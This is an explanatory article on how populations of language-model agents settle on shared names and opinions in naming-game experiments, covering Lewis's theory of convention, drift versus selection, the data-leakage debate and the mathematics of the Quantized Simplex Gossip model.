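# How populations of language-model agents form shared conventions and opinions, and how arbitrary early choices become entrenched

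## Conventions, chance and two meanings of polarisation

A language model is a program that continues text. When many copies of one model exchange messages, and each copy's answers depend on the messages it has already received, the group can settle on a shared name, opinion or favourite that no copy was biased towards at the start. Researchers study this mostly in small artificial games, where they can control each copy's input and restart the same group from the beginning.

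The simplest of these is the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and choose a name for the same object. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, ran a version with 24 agents and three permitted names. In a sample prompt from the paper, the object is a code, "ref_07", and the names are the meaningless strings "hdsad", "vokhg" and "fmhja". At each step, the software picks a speaker and a listener at random. Each chooses a name from its own record of past exchanges, without seeing the other's choice. The listener then adds the name the speaker chose to its record, which holds the last ten names it has received. Agents get no reward for matching, and no name is better than another. Yet the agents converge on one name within a run, and each of the three names wins in at least one run.

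### What an agent is, and how it learns

An agent in these experiments is a language model that software runs repeatedly with its own prompt and its own record of past exchanges. All 24 agents in the game use the same model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, with the same weights (the internal numbers set during training). They differ only in the record that the software pastes into each agent's prompt.

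Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Saying that an agent prefers a name means only that the name has a higher probability than the others. A start is neutral when no agent prefers any option and no option is better than another. Neutrality has to be arranged, because a model may favour whichever name comes first in a list. Tanaka's software therefore shuffles the names at every exchange.

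As the record fills up, the probabilities change. A model that has read "vokhg" several times in its prompt becomes more likely to produce it, although its weights have not changed. This effect of examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Suppose that each name an agent receives moves its probabilities a fifth of the way towards certainty of producing that name. An agent that starts with a one-in-three chance of producing each of three names and then receives "vokhg" once will produce "vokhg" next time with a probability of about 47 per cent, and each of the other two with a probability of about 27 per cent.

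Most work on in-context learning assumes that the examples come from a fixed source outside the model. In the naming game they come from other agents, whose own probabilities are shifting because they are learning from examples too. Tanaka calls this mutual in-context learning. A speaker that is evenly split between three names must still produce one, so it picks at random, and the listener treats the name as if the speaker had a reason for choosing it. The listener is then a little more likely to repeat the name to someone else, and an early lead of this kind tends to grow, which sociologists call cumulative advantage.

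### Lewis on convention

People also follow many rules that could just as well have been different. The standard philosophical account of such rules, David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), starts from what he calls coordination problems. These are situations in which each person's best action depends on what the others do, and more than one combination of actions would suit everybody. Drivers on a winding two-lane road, for example, care little whether traffic keeps to the left or the right, as long as everyone keeps to the same side.

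In Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do. His fuller version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, also requires an alternative regularity that everyone would want everyone to follow if nearly everyone followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Conventions are arbitrary because such an alternative exists. Eating and sleeping are universal but have no such alternative, so they are not conventions.

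How the regularity began matters little on this account. Two people who met somewhere by luck yesterday have a reason to go back there today, each hoping to find the other, and every success adds another precedent. Lewis gives an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to be cut off after three minutes. Residents developed a rule that the original caller would ring back, though it could have been the person called or the older of the two. New residents heard of the rule or learned it from experience, and it lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs stopped.

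The agents fit this definition imperfectly. Lewis's drivers want to match and have expectations about one another's expectations, whereas Tanaka's agents get no reward for matching, and the experiment doesn't test whether a language model expects anything. Other philosophers require less. Ruth Millikan defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical paper which argues that a single person can have conventions, illustrates her view with two habits that children might pick up from a parent. Saying "gesundheit" after a sneeze is a convention, but slicing bread with a knife is not, because people keep doing it for the reason that it works well. The paper nonetheless treats Lewis's view as arguably still the received one.

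Tyler Burge, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, imagines an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argues that they still speak it by convention, because they learned it through historical accident and could have learned another with about the same effort. A convention can therefore be arbitrary even if the people who follow it know of no alternative. This seems true of language models too. A convention, defined loosely enough to cover both drivers and agents, is a choice that members of a group keep to because others do, when another choice would have worked equally well.

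### When arbitrariness costs something

A convention is not worse for being arbitrary. Oberlin lost almost nothing by having the caller ring back. Conventions become a problem when the options differ in quality and a group has settled on the worse one. Lewis borrows an example from Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay together, or rabbits if each goes off alone. In the Stanford article's two-hunter version, a stag is worth 2 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1, but a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases hares gets nothing. If each expects the other to chase hares, each does best to chase hares too, and both get 1 instead of 2.

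Lewis counts this as a convention, though not a good one. Seumas Miller disagrees, arguing that someone hunting hares does not care whether the others do the same. Whether or not it is a convention, the hunters are stuck, because all of them would gain by switching together but each would lose by switching alone. Lewis points out that a poor form of money can persist for the same reason. A tradesman may dislike bulky coins, but he would be worse off refusing them when everybody else takes them.

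A convention can also suit everyone who takes part in it while harming others. Lewis describes a few firms that dominate a market and are content with it. They dare not agree on prices openly, which would be an illegal conspiracy, so they fall into the habit of following one firm's lead. This solves the firms' problem at their customers' expense. Lewis's conditions for a convention cover only the preferences of people inside the population, so a regularity can meet all of them and still harm outsiders.

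Another risk with language models is that people may mistake agreement for evidence. If 24 doctors examine a patient separately and all name the same illness, their agreement is strong evidence, but it may be worth little more than the first guess if each doctor hears a colleague's guess before answering. Tanaka likewise concludes that agreement alone does not show that language-model agents have reasoned together or pooled what they know. Agreement in the naming game misleads nobody, because there is no right name for "ref_07". For the same reason, the game can show only that agents reach agreement without reasoning together or pooling knowledge, and other kinds of experiment are needed to measure how often this happens when a question has a right answer.

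### Social representations

Tanaka presents the work as a step towards understanding "social representation formation", a phrase that may mislead readers who know it from social psychology. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici introduced the term "social representation" in 1961, in a study of how the French public received psychoanalysis. He meant the shared ideas and images that a group uses to make something unfamiliar familiar.

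*Familiarising the Unfamiliar* (de-Graft Aikins, 2012) describes two processes that make unfamiliar things familiar. Anchoring places the unfamiliar thing in a category that people already have. Psychoanalysis, for example, seemed odd in 1950s France because it was a medical treatment without medicine, and people likened it to Catholic confession. Objectification turns an abstract idea into something that people can picture. The theory has critics. Gustav Jahoda noticed that the people who knew most about psychoanalysis compared it with confession most often, although they should have needed the comparison least if its purpose was to make something alien familiar. About half of the working-class respondents said that they knew nothing about psychoanalysis, so it remained unfamiliar to them. De-Graft Aikins herself points to African communities that seek out unfamiliar things for the power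 they attribute to them, where Moscovici would have predicted resistance.

Tanaka uses "social representation" much more narrowly and does not cite Moscovici. In the naming game, the agents develop a common tendency to attach a certain string of letters to a certain code. Neither the string nor the code has any content, so there is no older idea to anchor the code to and nothing to picture. A social representation here is just an agreed label, and none of the findings bear on how a society comes to terms with something that disturbs it.

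### Two meanings of polarisation

"Polarisation" is the word more likely to mislead, because its two meanings are nearly opposite. In ordinary speech, a polarised country has split into camps that hold different positions and keep them. Tanaka uses the word as a physicist might, and compares it to magnetisation, which is strongest when all the small parts of a magnet point the same way. The paper's measure of polarisation, U (the sum of the squares of the names' average probabilities), measures how far the population's average has moved from an even spread towards one name. With three names, U is one third when the average is perfectly even and 1 when every agent is certain to give the same name, so a population in full agreement counts as fully polarised.

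If 24 agents are undecided between two names, Dog and Cat, and each has an even chance of saying either, U has its lowest possible value, one half. U is also one half if twelve agents always say Dog and the other twelve always say Cat, because the population's average is still half Dog and half Cat. Yet most people would call this second population as polarised as it can be. If all 24 agents then switch to Dog, U rises to 1, even though there are no longer two camps.

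A second quantity in Tanaka's paper, the "disagreement energy" V, distinguishes the two camps from the undecided population. V is the sum of the agents' squared distances from their average. It is 0 for the undecided population, 12 for the two camps and 0 for the unanimous population. U alone is informative about camps only near 1, the top of its range, where it rules out a sizeable minority. A low U is compatible with both general indifference and two hostile camps.

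### Drift, selection and lock-in

A population can move towards one option by chance. In a small, isolated village where children take their father's surname, some surnames die out because the last families to bear them happen to have only daughters. After enough generations, most of the village may share one surname, even though it gave no advantage in having sons. This undirected change, caused by random sampling, is called drift. Population geneticists use it as a baseline for what would happen to a gene that made no difference to its carriers. Tanaka applies the idea to the naming game and calls it "memetic drift".

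Selection is change that happens because one option has a systematic advantage. "Phone" displaced "telephone" in everyday talk, probably because it is easier to say. With language models, the advantage may be a bias from training, so an option can win repeatedly even though it is no better than its rivals.

A single unanimous population cannot show whether selection or drift produced its convention, but repeated runs from the same start can. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a two-name game 40 times for each of several pairs of names. Populations choosing between X and Y settled on X in all 40 runs, and those choosing between Alice and Bob always settled on Alice. Chance alone would almost never produce such results, so this is selection. With F and J, 24 runs ended on F and 16 on J. The paper counts this pair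 too as a case of bias, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so drift alone could account for it. Some philosophers, among them Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, hold that arbitrariness is a matter of degree and depends partly on how likely an outcome was to emerge. By that test, settling on X was much less arbitrary than settling on F, even if Y would have made an equally good name.

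Lock-in occurs when an outcome, once established, persists because others already follow it, even where an alternative would be as good or better. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, and even a Swede who was convinced that the right was better had good reason to stay on the left until everybody moved. *Convention for One* gives driving on the right as an example of a convention so widespread and institutionalised that it is very hard to change, and fashion as a case where small changes never stop. How an outcome arose does not decide how firmly it holds, so a name that won by luck can be as hard to replace as one that won through a bias.

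The research literature uses "drift" in two nearly opposite senses. In genetics, it means random change. Several papers on language models that exchange opinions instead use it for a systematic movement of agents' opinions towards one position, which selection is more likely to cause than chance. The mathematics of random processes also uses "drift" for directional movement, and Tanaka's paper contains both senses. Its main text uses the word for the effects of chance, but an equation in an appendix divides the movement of the population's average into a "drift" term, which grows with the bias towards one name, and a "diffusion" term for the random part. A reader who applies the main text's definition to that equation will attribute the effect of the bias to chance.

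## Agents rewarded for choosing the same name

The agents in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*, May 2025) earned points for choosing the same name, whereas Tanaka's agents settle on a name without any reward. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli counted which names won and also measured how individual agents respond to their first few encounters, which helps explain where a group's preference comes from.

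### The rules

The standard version has 24 agents and ten permitted names, each a single letter. At each step, the software picks two agents at random. It shows each agent the ten letters in a new random order, along with a record of that agent's last five encounters, which lists what it chose, what its partner chose, and the points it won or lost. Both agents choose at the same time. If they choose the same letter, each gains 100 points, and if not, each loses 50. The software then adds the result to both records.

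The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", with no mention of a population, and asks which letter Player 1 should pick to collect the most points. An agent therefore cannot know that its partner keeps changing, and it gets no reward for agreement across the group. The prompt also tells the model to think step by step, but the model has to give its answer before its reason, and the software cuts the output off after six tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves room for little more than the letter. The researchers wanted the answer first because writing out a reason might bias the choice. The agents thus respond immediately to a record, without written deliberation. Some choices were not sensible, since agents occasionally accepted a loss to reduce their partner's score.

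All the agents in a population ran on the same model. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Populations of all four models reached consensus, and all but the Llama 2 populations did so within 15 population rounds. A population round has as many pairwise interactions as there are agents, so 15 rounds are 360 encounters, or about 30 for each agent. Llama 3 agents also reached consensus in groups of up to 200, and with all 26 letters to choose from. The larger groups took about as many population rounds as the small ones, but group size can matter in other ways, which *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) examines.

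### From scattered letters to one

In one plotted run of Llama 3.1 agents, several letters are almost equally common at first. Most encounters fail, because two agents that choose evenly among ten letters match only one time in ten. Pairs also cannot settle into private habits, because an agent meets the same partner twice in a row only one time in 23. Then one letter becomes more common than the others, and soon every agent uses it.

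To see what individual agents were doing, the researchers limited the choice to two letters, Q and M. When a Llama 3.1 agent matched its partner in its first encounter, it repeated that letter 99.4 per cent of the time. When it failed to match, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time.

This rule would not produce agreement if agents followed it strictly. Two agents that match keep their letters, and two that don't match swap them, so the number of agents using each letter stays the same. The group can reach consensus only because agents with longer records depart from the rule, which they start to do as soon as their records hold two encounters.

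### The minimal naming game

The curves from these populations resemble those of the minimal naming game, a much older model whose agents are a few lines of code. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues described it in 2006 in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Each agent has an initially empty list of names for an object. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker says a name from its list to a randomly chosen hearer, inventing one first if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise, the hearer adds it.

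Such a population always reaches consensus eventually. Whatever names are on the agents' lists, there is some chance that one agent will speak twice to each of the others and say the same name every time, which would leave every agent with only that name. This chance is tiny but never disappears, so with unlimited time the population must reach consensus, either this way or sooner. The consensus is then permanent, because no agent has another name to say.

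In practice, agreement comes much sooner and fairly suddenly. A population of 1,000 agents invents about 500 names. At first the agents' lists of names grow longer and few pairs match. Once overlaps between the lists become common, the unsuccessful names disappear quickly. The number of encounters needed for consensus grows roughly as the population size to the power of 1.5, so four times as many agents need about eight times as many encounters.

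The names in this model differ only in when an agent invents them. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, simulated 100,000 runs with 1,000 agents and found that a name's chance of winning fell exponentially with the time of its invention. The population still settled on a single name when every agent started with a different one, so agreement did not require any name to have a head start.

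With only two names, A and B, a short equation describes how a lead grows. Let *u* be the fraction of agents that hold only A minus the fraction that hold only B, and let *z* be the fraction that hold both. On average, under the rules above,

*du/dt = z × u*.

The lead grows in proportion to its own size for as long as some agents hold both names. The equation allows a perfect tie, with about 38 per cent of agents holding only A, 38 per cent only B and 24 per cent both. But a tie never lasted in the simulations, because a few chance encounters are enough to upset it, and the imbalance then grows until one name has taken over.

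Ashery and colleagues ran the minimal game with the same small pool of letters and found that its success rate rose much as it did among the language models. This suggests that sudden agreement requires no understanding of language. But the language models may not follow the same rules, because quite different rules can produce similar curves, and the language models keep a record of encounters, whereas agents in the minimal game keep lists of names. In the minimal game, names invented at the same time are also equally likely to win unless the programmer adds a preference, while among the language models some letters won far more often than others.

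### When listeners make mistakes

Agents in the minimal game never make a mistake about which names they know. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a language model judges whether the listener knows the name the speaker uses. Ordinary code chooses that name. The model sees it along with the listener's list, and answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, the software treats the round as a match and both agents delete their other names. If the answer is no, the software treats the round as a failure, and the listener's list then includes the name.

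The model can make two kinds of error. It may reject a name that is on the listener's list, which the researchers call a missed collapse because both agents' lists should have shrunk to that one name. Or it may accept a name that is not on the list, which they call a repaint. The listener then replaces its whole list with the new name, and the speaker deletes its other names too.

How often each error occurs depends on the model and its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Near zero, a model almost always gives its most likely answer. The 2025 experiment used a single temperature, 0.5. De Nobili and colleagues tested eleven temperatures, from 0.05 to 2.0, with three small models and populations of up to 150 agents.

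- **Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters)** made more errors of both kinds as the temperature rose. At 2.0, listeners recognised a known name only about 55 per cent of the time, and early in the game they accepted about half of the names that they did not know. Consensus took roughly four times as long at the highest temperature as at the lowest.
- **Mistral (7 billion)** made few errors at any temperature, and temperature had no measurable effect on the time to consensus.
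- **Phi-3 (14 billion)**, from Microsoft, almost never accepted an unknown name but often rejected known ones. It recognised about 75 per cent of known names at 0.05 and only 30 per cent at 2.0.

Phi-3 populations were slower to agree at the low temperature, even though they made fewer mistakes there. At 0.05, each agent accumulated more than 30 names, and the group had not agreed after 175,000 encounters. At 2.0, agents held fewer than about four names on average, and this fell to roughly one within about 10,000 encounters. The abstract's claim that consensus is "always reached" does not hold for the lowest-temperature Phi-3 runs within the time simulated.

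De Nobili and colleagues attribute the faster agreement to the shorter lists, and think a few wrong acceptances may also have helped. Early in a game, when dozens of names are in circulation, wrong acceptances mostly slow agreement by moving listeners to names with no particular support. Late in a game, they can speed it up. If two or three names are deadlocked, one agent wrongly dropping its name may be enough for the majority to absorb the rest.

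The equation for two names can include both errors. If listeners accept a share *π* of known names and a share *φ* of unknown ones, the lead changes at the rate

*du/dt = (z/2) × (3π − 2φ − 1) × u*.

With perfect listeners, *π* is 1 and *φ* is 0, which gives the earlier equation. A lead grows only if 3*π* − 2*φ* is greater than 1. Listeners that never accept an unknown name therefore need to recognise a known one more than a third of the time. If they accept a quarter of unknown names, they need to recognise known ones more than half the time. For Phi-3 at a temperature of 2.0, the value is 0.9, slightly below the threshold, but its populations still reached consensus. The researchers suggest that the threshold is sharp only in very large populations. The equation also ignores changes in the error rates during the runs.

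The wording of the prompt makes the error rates hard to interpret. The listener has to answer whether to add the new word to the list. If it took this literally, it would say no to a word it already had, and the software would count that as a mistake. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that another phrasing could change the rates, but did not test one. Their results are better evidence that errors can work in both directions than that Phi-3 is a cautious listener.

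### Which name wins

De Nobili and colleagues measured how fast groups agree but not what they agree on. In the 2025 experiment, the winning letter was often predictable. With the whole alphabet available, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A before any interaction, and their populations consistently settled on A. The individual agents' bias carried over to the group, which is the simplest kind of selection.

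The researchers measured individual and collective bias separately to find out whether a group could favour a letter that its members did not. For individual bias, they had agents with empty records choose between Q and M thousands of times, and treated a model as neutral if a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven more than 5 per cent of the time. By this test, all four models were neutral. For collective bias, they started 40 populations of each model from empty records and counted how many ended on each letter. The last column below adds how often 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the populations did.

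| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M | Chance of so uneven a split with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | under 1 in a billion |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | under 1 in a billion |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | about 1 in 5 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | about 1 in 12 |

The results for the three Llama models are overwhelming evidence of collective bias. Claude's result would fail the 5 per cent test that Ashery and colleagues applied to individual agents, but they still count it as collective bias, along with the 24-to-16 split between F and J. Forty runs are too few to distinguish an even chance of either name from a 60 per cent chance of F, so a bias may exist in both cases, but the data do not establish it. Each model and each pair of names needs a separate test for collective bias.

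Interaction can amplify a small initial preference. When the researchers added a slight preference for one name to the minimal game, populations reliably settled on that name. This could partly explain the result for Llama 3.1, whose first choices leaned towards M, though too slightly for the test to detect a preference. But Llama 3 agents settled on M every time even though their first choices leaned slightly towards Q.

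A better explanation comes from the records of agents that have failed twice to match their partners. When a Llama 3.1 agent has chosen Q and met an agent that chose M, then switched to M and met one that chose Q, it chooses M on its third turn 55 per cent of the time. When the letters in that history are swapped, the agent chooses M 85 per cent of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, it would choose Q 55 per cent of the time in the second case.

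Across the eight most common records of two encounters, the average probability of choosing M is 56.3 per cent. About four fifths of the 6.3-point excess over an even split comes from one pair of mirror-image records. Once M has a small lead, agents meet it and match on it more often, so the lead grows until the whole population uses M.

Baronchelli's summary of the finding in a university press release by Quadir, "Bias doesn't always come from within", is only partly right, because the tendency to choose M after two failures is a fixed property of the model. Anyone could discover it by showing a single agent the right record. The researchers did something close to this when they mapped two models' responses to every possible record of five encounters.

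One cannot learn from an isolated agent how often each record will come up. Llama 3.1 agents choose M slightly less than half the time on their second turn, so a forecast based on that turn would wrongly predict that M loses. The model's responses are already uneven before the agents interact, and the interaction determines which of those responses matter.

The unevenness does not seem to come only from fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers gave a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been fine-tuned a choice between two random strings of letters and numbers. Its first choices were split almost evenly, but by the second encounter it chose one string 63 per cent of the time. This version was much less consistent in repeating choices that had succeeded, and the researchers report only its first three choices, not whether a population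 of such agents would agree.

### Whether the models already know the game

Researchers have written about coordination games for decades, and much of that work is probably in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply be reproducing it. They showed the rules of the 2025 experiment to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified the setup as a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on a single choice.

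The original researchers had already quizzed the agents about the rules, the order of past events and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80 per cent, with Llama 2 doing worst because it miscounted past choices. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as a narrative or as bullet points, or replaced the letters with random strings, Llama 3 populations still reached consensus and favoured particular names. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one phrasing or on the familiarity of certain letters. But these checks are weak evidence against Barrie and Törnberg's objection, since a model that remembered the game from its training would also pass the quiz, and would recognise the payoffs whatever the options were called.

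Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, concede that contamination can ruin some experiments. When they informally tried the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, most models said they were relying on published research. But they think the naming game is different. When they asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. The advice to stick with the first success makes sense with a single partner, but in a population it would leave different pairs using different names. They also point out that some populations gave up an established name, with or without pressure from a few stubborn agents, which a memorised script would be unlikely to include.

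What a model says it would do is weak evidence of what it does, which weakens the questionnaire evidence on both sides. Still, the reply is persuasive about which name wins. Nothing in the literature on coordination games favours M over Q, so knowing the game cannot explain why M won 40 times out of 40. The reply is less persuasive about why agents try to match. They may have learned to do so from descriptions of such games, or they may be following the prompt, which includes the rule that matching earns points. Flint Ashery and colleagues themselves call repeating a success a natural inference from the prompt. Either way, the aim of matching did not come from the agents' interactions with each other.

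Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code makes agents discard other names after a match, which makes agreement trivial. Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game and note that it treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why one name keeps winning. The rule may also have had little effect on what the models read, because the published table of early choices includes records that still contain a mismatch after a later match. The objection applies more clearly to the 2026 study, where the software deletes names after every "yes" and the model decides only when that happens.

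Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model could have read about, though they doubt anyone can rule out contamination without controlling the training data. They add that people have the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. A more modest remedy is to take the reward out of the prompt, so that agents have no stated reason to match.

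## Agreement produced by chance alone

Tanaka built a mathematical model called Quantized Simplex Gossip to explain how agents come to agree without any reward. In computer science, "gossip" means a procedure in which random pairs exchange information. A simplex is the set of all ways to divide a probability of 1 among a fixed number of options. The messages are "quantized" because they contain whole names. An agent may lean 60 per cent towards a name, but it can only say the name or not.

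### The rules of the model

The model has *N* agents and *K* names. Each agent holds a probability for every name, and its probabilities add up to 1. At each step, a random speaker draws *m* names from its own probabilities, with repeats allowed, and sends them to a random listener. Only the shares matter, so three Dogs and one Cat amount to a message of 75 per cent Dog and 25 per cent Cat. The listener moves a fraction *α* of the way from its old probabilities towards the message:

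*new probabilities = (1 − α) × old probabilities + α × message*.

If α is 0.2, a listener evenly split between Dog and Cat moves to 60 per cent Dog after hearing one "Dog", but only to 55 per cent after receiving three Dogs and a Cat. The speaker does not change in either case.

The fraction α represents how strongly one more example in the prompt affects a language model's next answer. Real language models are unlikely to follow such a simple rule, because the first name added to an empty record probably has more effect than the tenth. Tanaka compares this mathematical model to the ideal gas law in physics, a simple starting point to which later theories can add detail.

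### Why samples upset an even start

Suppose that every agent begins with the same probability, 1/K, for each of the K names. If speakers could send the probabilities themselves, listeners would receive probabilities identical to their own and would not change, so the population would stay undecided forever. If the agents began with different probabilities, exchanging them would make the agents more alike, but they would settle on a shared mixture, such as 55 per cent Dog and 45 per cent Cat, and go on using both names.

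A speaker that is undecided between names still has to say one. The listener hears only that name and becomes a little more likely to repeat it.

In the Gossip model, if a name's average probability is 60 per cent now, its expected average is 60 per cent at every later step. The leading name therefore does not gain ground on average, unlike in the minimal naming game. The average changes at random, like the money of two gamblers who play a fair game until one has lost everything. It stops changing only when every agent is certain of the same name, because then every speaker must say it.

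The polarisation measure U, which is the sum of the squares of the average probabilities, records this wandering whatever its direction. When a listener moves, the population's average moves by α/N times the difference between the message and the listener's old probabilities. Call this difference *d*. Squaring the new average gives

*new U = U + (2α/N) × (average · d) + (α²/N²) × |d|²*.

Here "average · d" is the sum of each name's average probability times its entry in *d*, and |d|² is the sum of the squared entries in *d*. The middle term is zero on average, because speakers and listeners come from the same population and a speaker's messages match its probabilities in the long run. The last term is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. Chance therefore moves the average in no particular direction, but on average it makes U rise.

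At an even start with one name per message, the entry in *d* is 1 − 1/K for the name that the speaker said and −1/K for each of the others. The squares add up to 1 − 1/K. Sending *m* independent names divides the expected value by *m*, so the expected growth of U at the first step is

*α²(1 − 1/K)/(mN²)*.

For 24 agents, ten names, α = 0.2 and one name per message, this is 0.04 × 0.9 / 576, or 0.0000625, when U is at its starting value of 0.1. The number of agents is squared because a change in one listener changes the average by only 1/N as much, and U is a sum of squares.

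After the first step, the agents no longer all have the same probabilities, and the disagreement energy V (the sum of their squared distances from the average) comes in as well. Tanaka's exact expression amounts to

*expected growth of U = (α²/N²) × [2V/(N − 1) + (1 − U − V/N)/m]*.

The part divided by *m* is the sampling noise, and the part with 2V comes from random meetings between agents that differ. Two camps of twelve agents each, one certain of Dog and the other of Cat, have the same U as 24 undecided agents, but their V is 12 instead of 0. Because every speaker in the two camps is certain, there is no sampling noise. Yet their U grows about twice as fast as the undecided agents' U, because whenever an agent hears the other camp's word, its own camp weakens.

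### How long agreement takes

To estimate the time to consensus, Tanaka uses a mean-field approximation, a calculation that replaces the individual agents by the population average. V then drops out, leaving

*dU/dt = (α²/(mN²)) × (1 − U)*,

where *t* counts interactions. Growth slows as U rises, because more certain speakers produce less noise. From an even start, U reaches a chosen level *L* after

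*t = (mN²/α²) × ln[(1 − 1/K)/(1 − L)]*.

With the same numbers as before and a level of 0.9, mN²/α² is 14,400 and the logarithm is about 2.2, so consensus takes about 31,600 interactions, or 1,300 population rounds. Doubling the number of agents would quadruple the interactions and double the rounds. Doubling the number of names per message would double the time, and doubling α would cut it to a quarter.

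These times are somewhat too long. Sampling pushes agents apart, so V does not stay at zero, and under the exact expression any difference between agents makes U grow faster. In the worked example, the average U would reach 0.9 after about 28,500 interactions. Differences between agents also make speakers more certain and their messages less noisy, and for this reason an appendix to Tanaka's paper says the times are too short when α is small. But the extra growth that these differences produce in the two-camp example is about twice as large as the loss of noise. If simulations of the model run slower than the approximation, something else must be the cause.

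When α is 1, a listener forgets everything else and copies the name it has just heard. The Gossip model then becomes the voter model, which mathematicians have studied since the 1970s. Consensus is certain, and each name wins with a probability equal to its initial share. This is because a name's expected share never changes and its final share is either 1 or 0, so its chance of ending at 1 must equal its initial share. Three names with equal initial shares therefore each have a one-in-three chance of winning, which is why Tanaka calls the outcome a lottery.

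For α below 1, Tanaka does not claim such a proof and relies on simulations, in which a winner emerges. But the exact expression implies that the expected distance between U and 1 shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. So U must eventually approach 1, although no agent ever becomes completely certain.

### When a small bias decides the winner

Now give one of two names a slight advantage. Whenever an agent speaks, a bias *h* multiplies the odds that it says the favoured name by *e* to the power of *h*. With h = 0.01, an evenly split speaker says the favoured name 50.25 per cent of the time. Tanaka's approximation for that name's chance of winning is

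*1/(1 + exp(−mNh/α))*.

With α = 0.2 and one name per message, the favoured name wins about 60 per cent of the time among 8 agents, about 77 per cent among 24, and almost always among 800. Each speaker has the same bias in all three cases, but random errors cancel out more fully in a larger population and the bias does not. Longer messages have a similar effect. If the 24 agents sent four names at a time, the favoured name would win 99 per cent of the time. A higher α makes chance more important. Raising it to 0.4 lowers the figure for 24 agents sending single names from 77 to 65 per cent.

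This makes neutrality hard to establish. Even with about 150,000 answers from isolated agents, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would distinguish 50.25 per cent from an even split only about half the time. The neutrality tests in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* used thousands of first choices, too few to rule out a bias of this size, yet such a bias would decide the outcome of nearly every run with 800 agents.

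The formula works best when α is small. An agent that is certain of a name says it regardless of the bias, so when α is 1 the bias affects only speakers that have not yet heard anything. Every copy of the winning name then traces back to one undecided speaker's choice, and the favoured name wins 50.25 per cent of the time regardless of the number of agents. Large groups amplify this bias only if their members stay partly undecided for a while.

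Tanaka also considers speakers that exaggerate their own leanings. The model raises each probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. When T is 0.5, an agent that leans 70 per cent towards Dog says "Dog" 84 per cent of the time. A T below 1 favours whichever name is ahead, so leads now grow on average, while a T above 1 pulls the population back towards an even spread. The strength of either effect relative to sampling noise is proportional to *mN/α × |1/T − 1|*. In a large population, chance may therefore determine only which name leads early, and exaggeration then increases that lead.

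### Neutral change in genes, words and first names

In 1968, the biologist Motoo Kimura proposed that most genetic change at the molecular level is due to drift among variants that make no difference to survival or reproduction. Biologists who doubt that neutral change is so common can still calculate what chance alone would produce and look for genes that depart from it.

The closest forerunner of the Gossip model comes from linguistics, though Tanaka does not cite it. In *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change*, Baxter, Blythe and colleagues describe speakers who track how often they hear each variant of a word or sound. When two speakers meet, each produces a random sample of variants according to their own frequencies. Both then adjust their frequencies slightly towards what they heard and what they said themselves. The size of the sample corresponds to *m*, and the weight of the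 adjustment to α. *Language change in a multiple group society* (2013) reports an earlier result that, in a simple version of this model, the time for one variant to displace another grows with the square of the number of speakers. The N² law is therefore older than the experiments with language models, and Tanaka's contribution is to propose and test that in-context learning follows it.

Such models also apply to learning that is more sophisticated than copying. Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, showed that when learners estimate the frequencies of linguistic variants by Bayesian inference and pass them on, the process is mathematically equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model of genetic drift in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) point out that drift affects rare words more, because learners hear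 fewer examples of them. For the same reason, chance has more effect on a name in the Gossip model when messages are short.

*Neutral evolution* (2011) defends such models as a baseline for language change. They assume that speakers sample evenly from the examples they remember, which means treating the variants as functionally and socially equivalent. The article also describes how several variants can coexist indefinitely if new ones keep arising, as mutations do in genetics. This may matter for language models, which usually leave some probability for a name missing from their records. The Gossip model does not allow for this, because an agent that is certain of a name can never say another.

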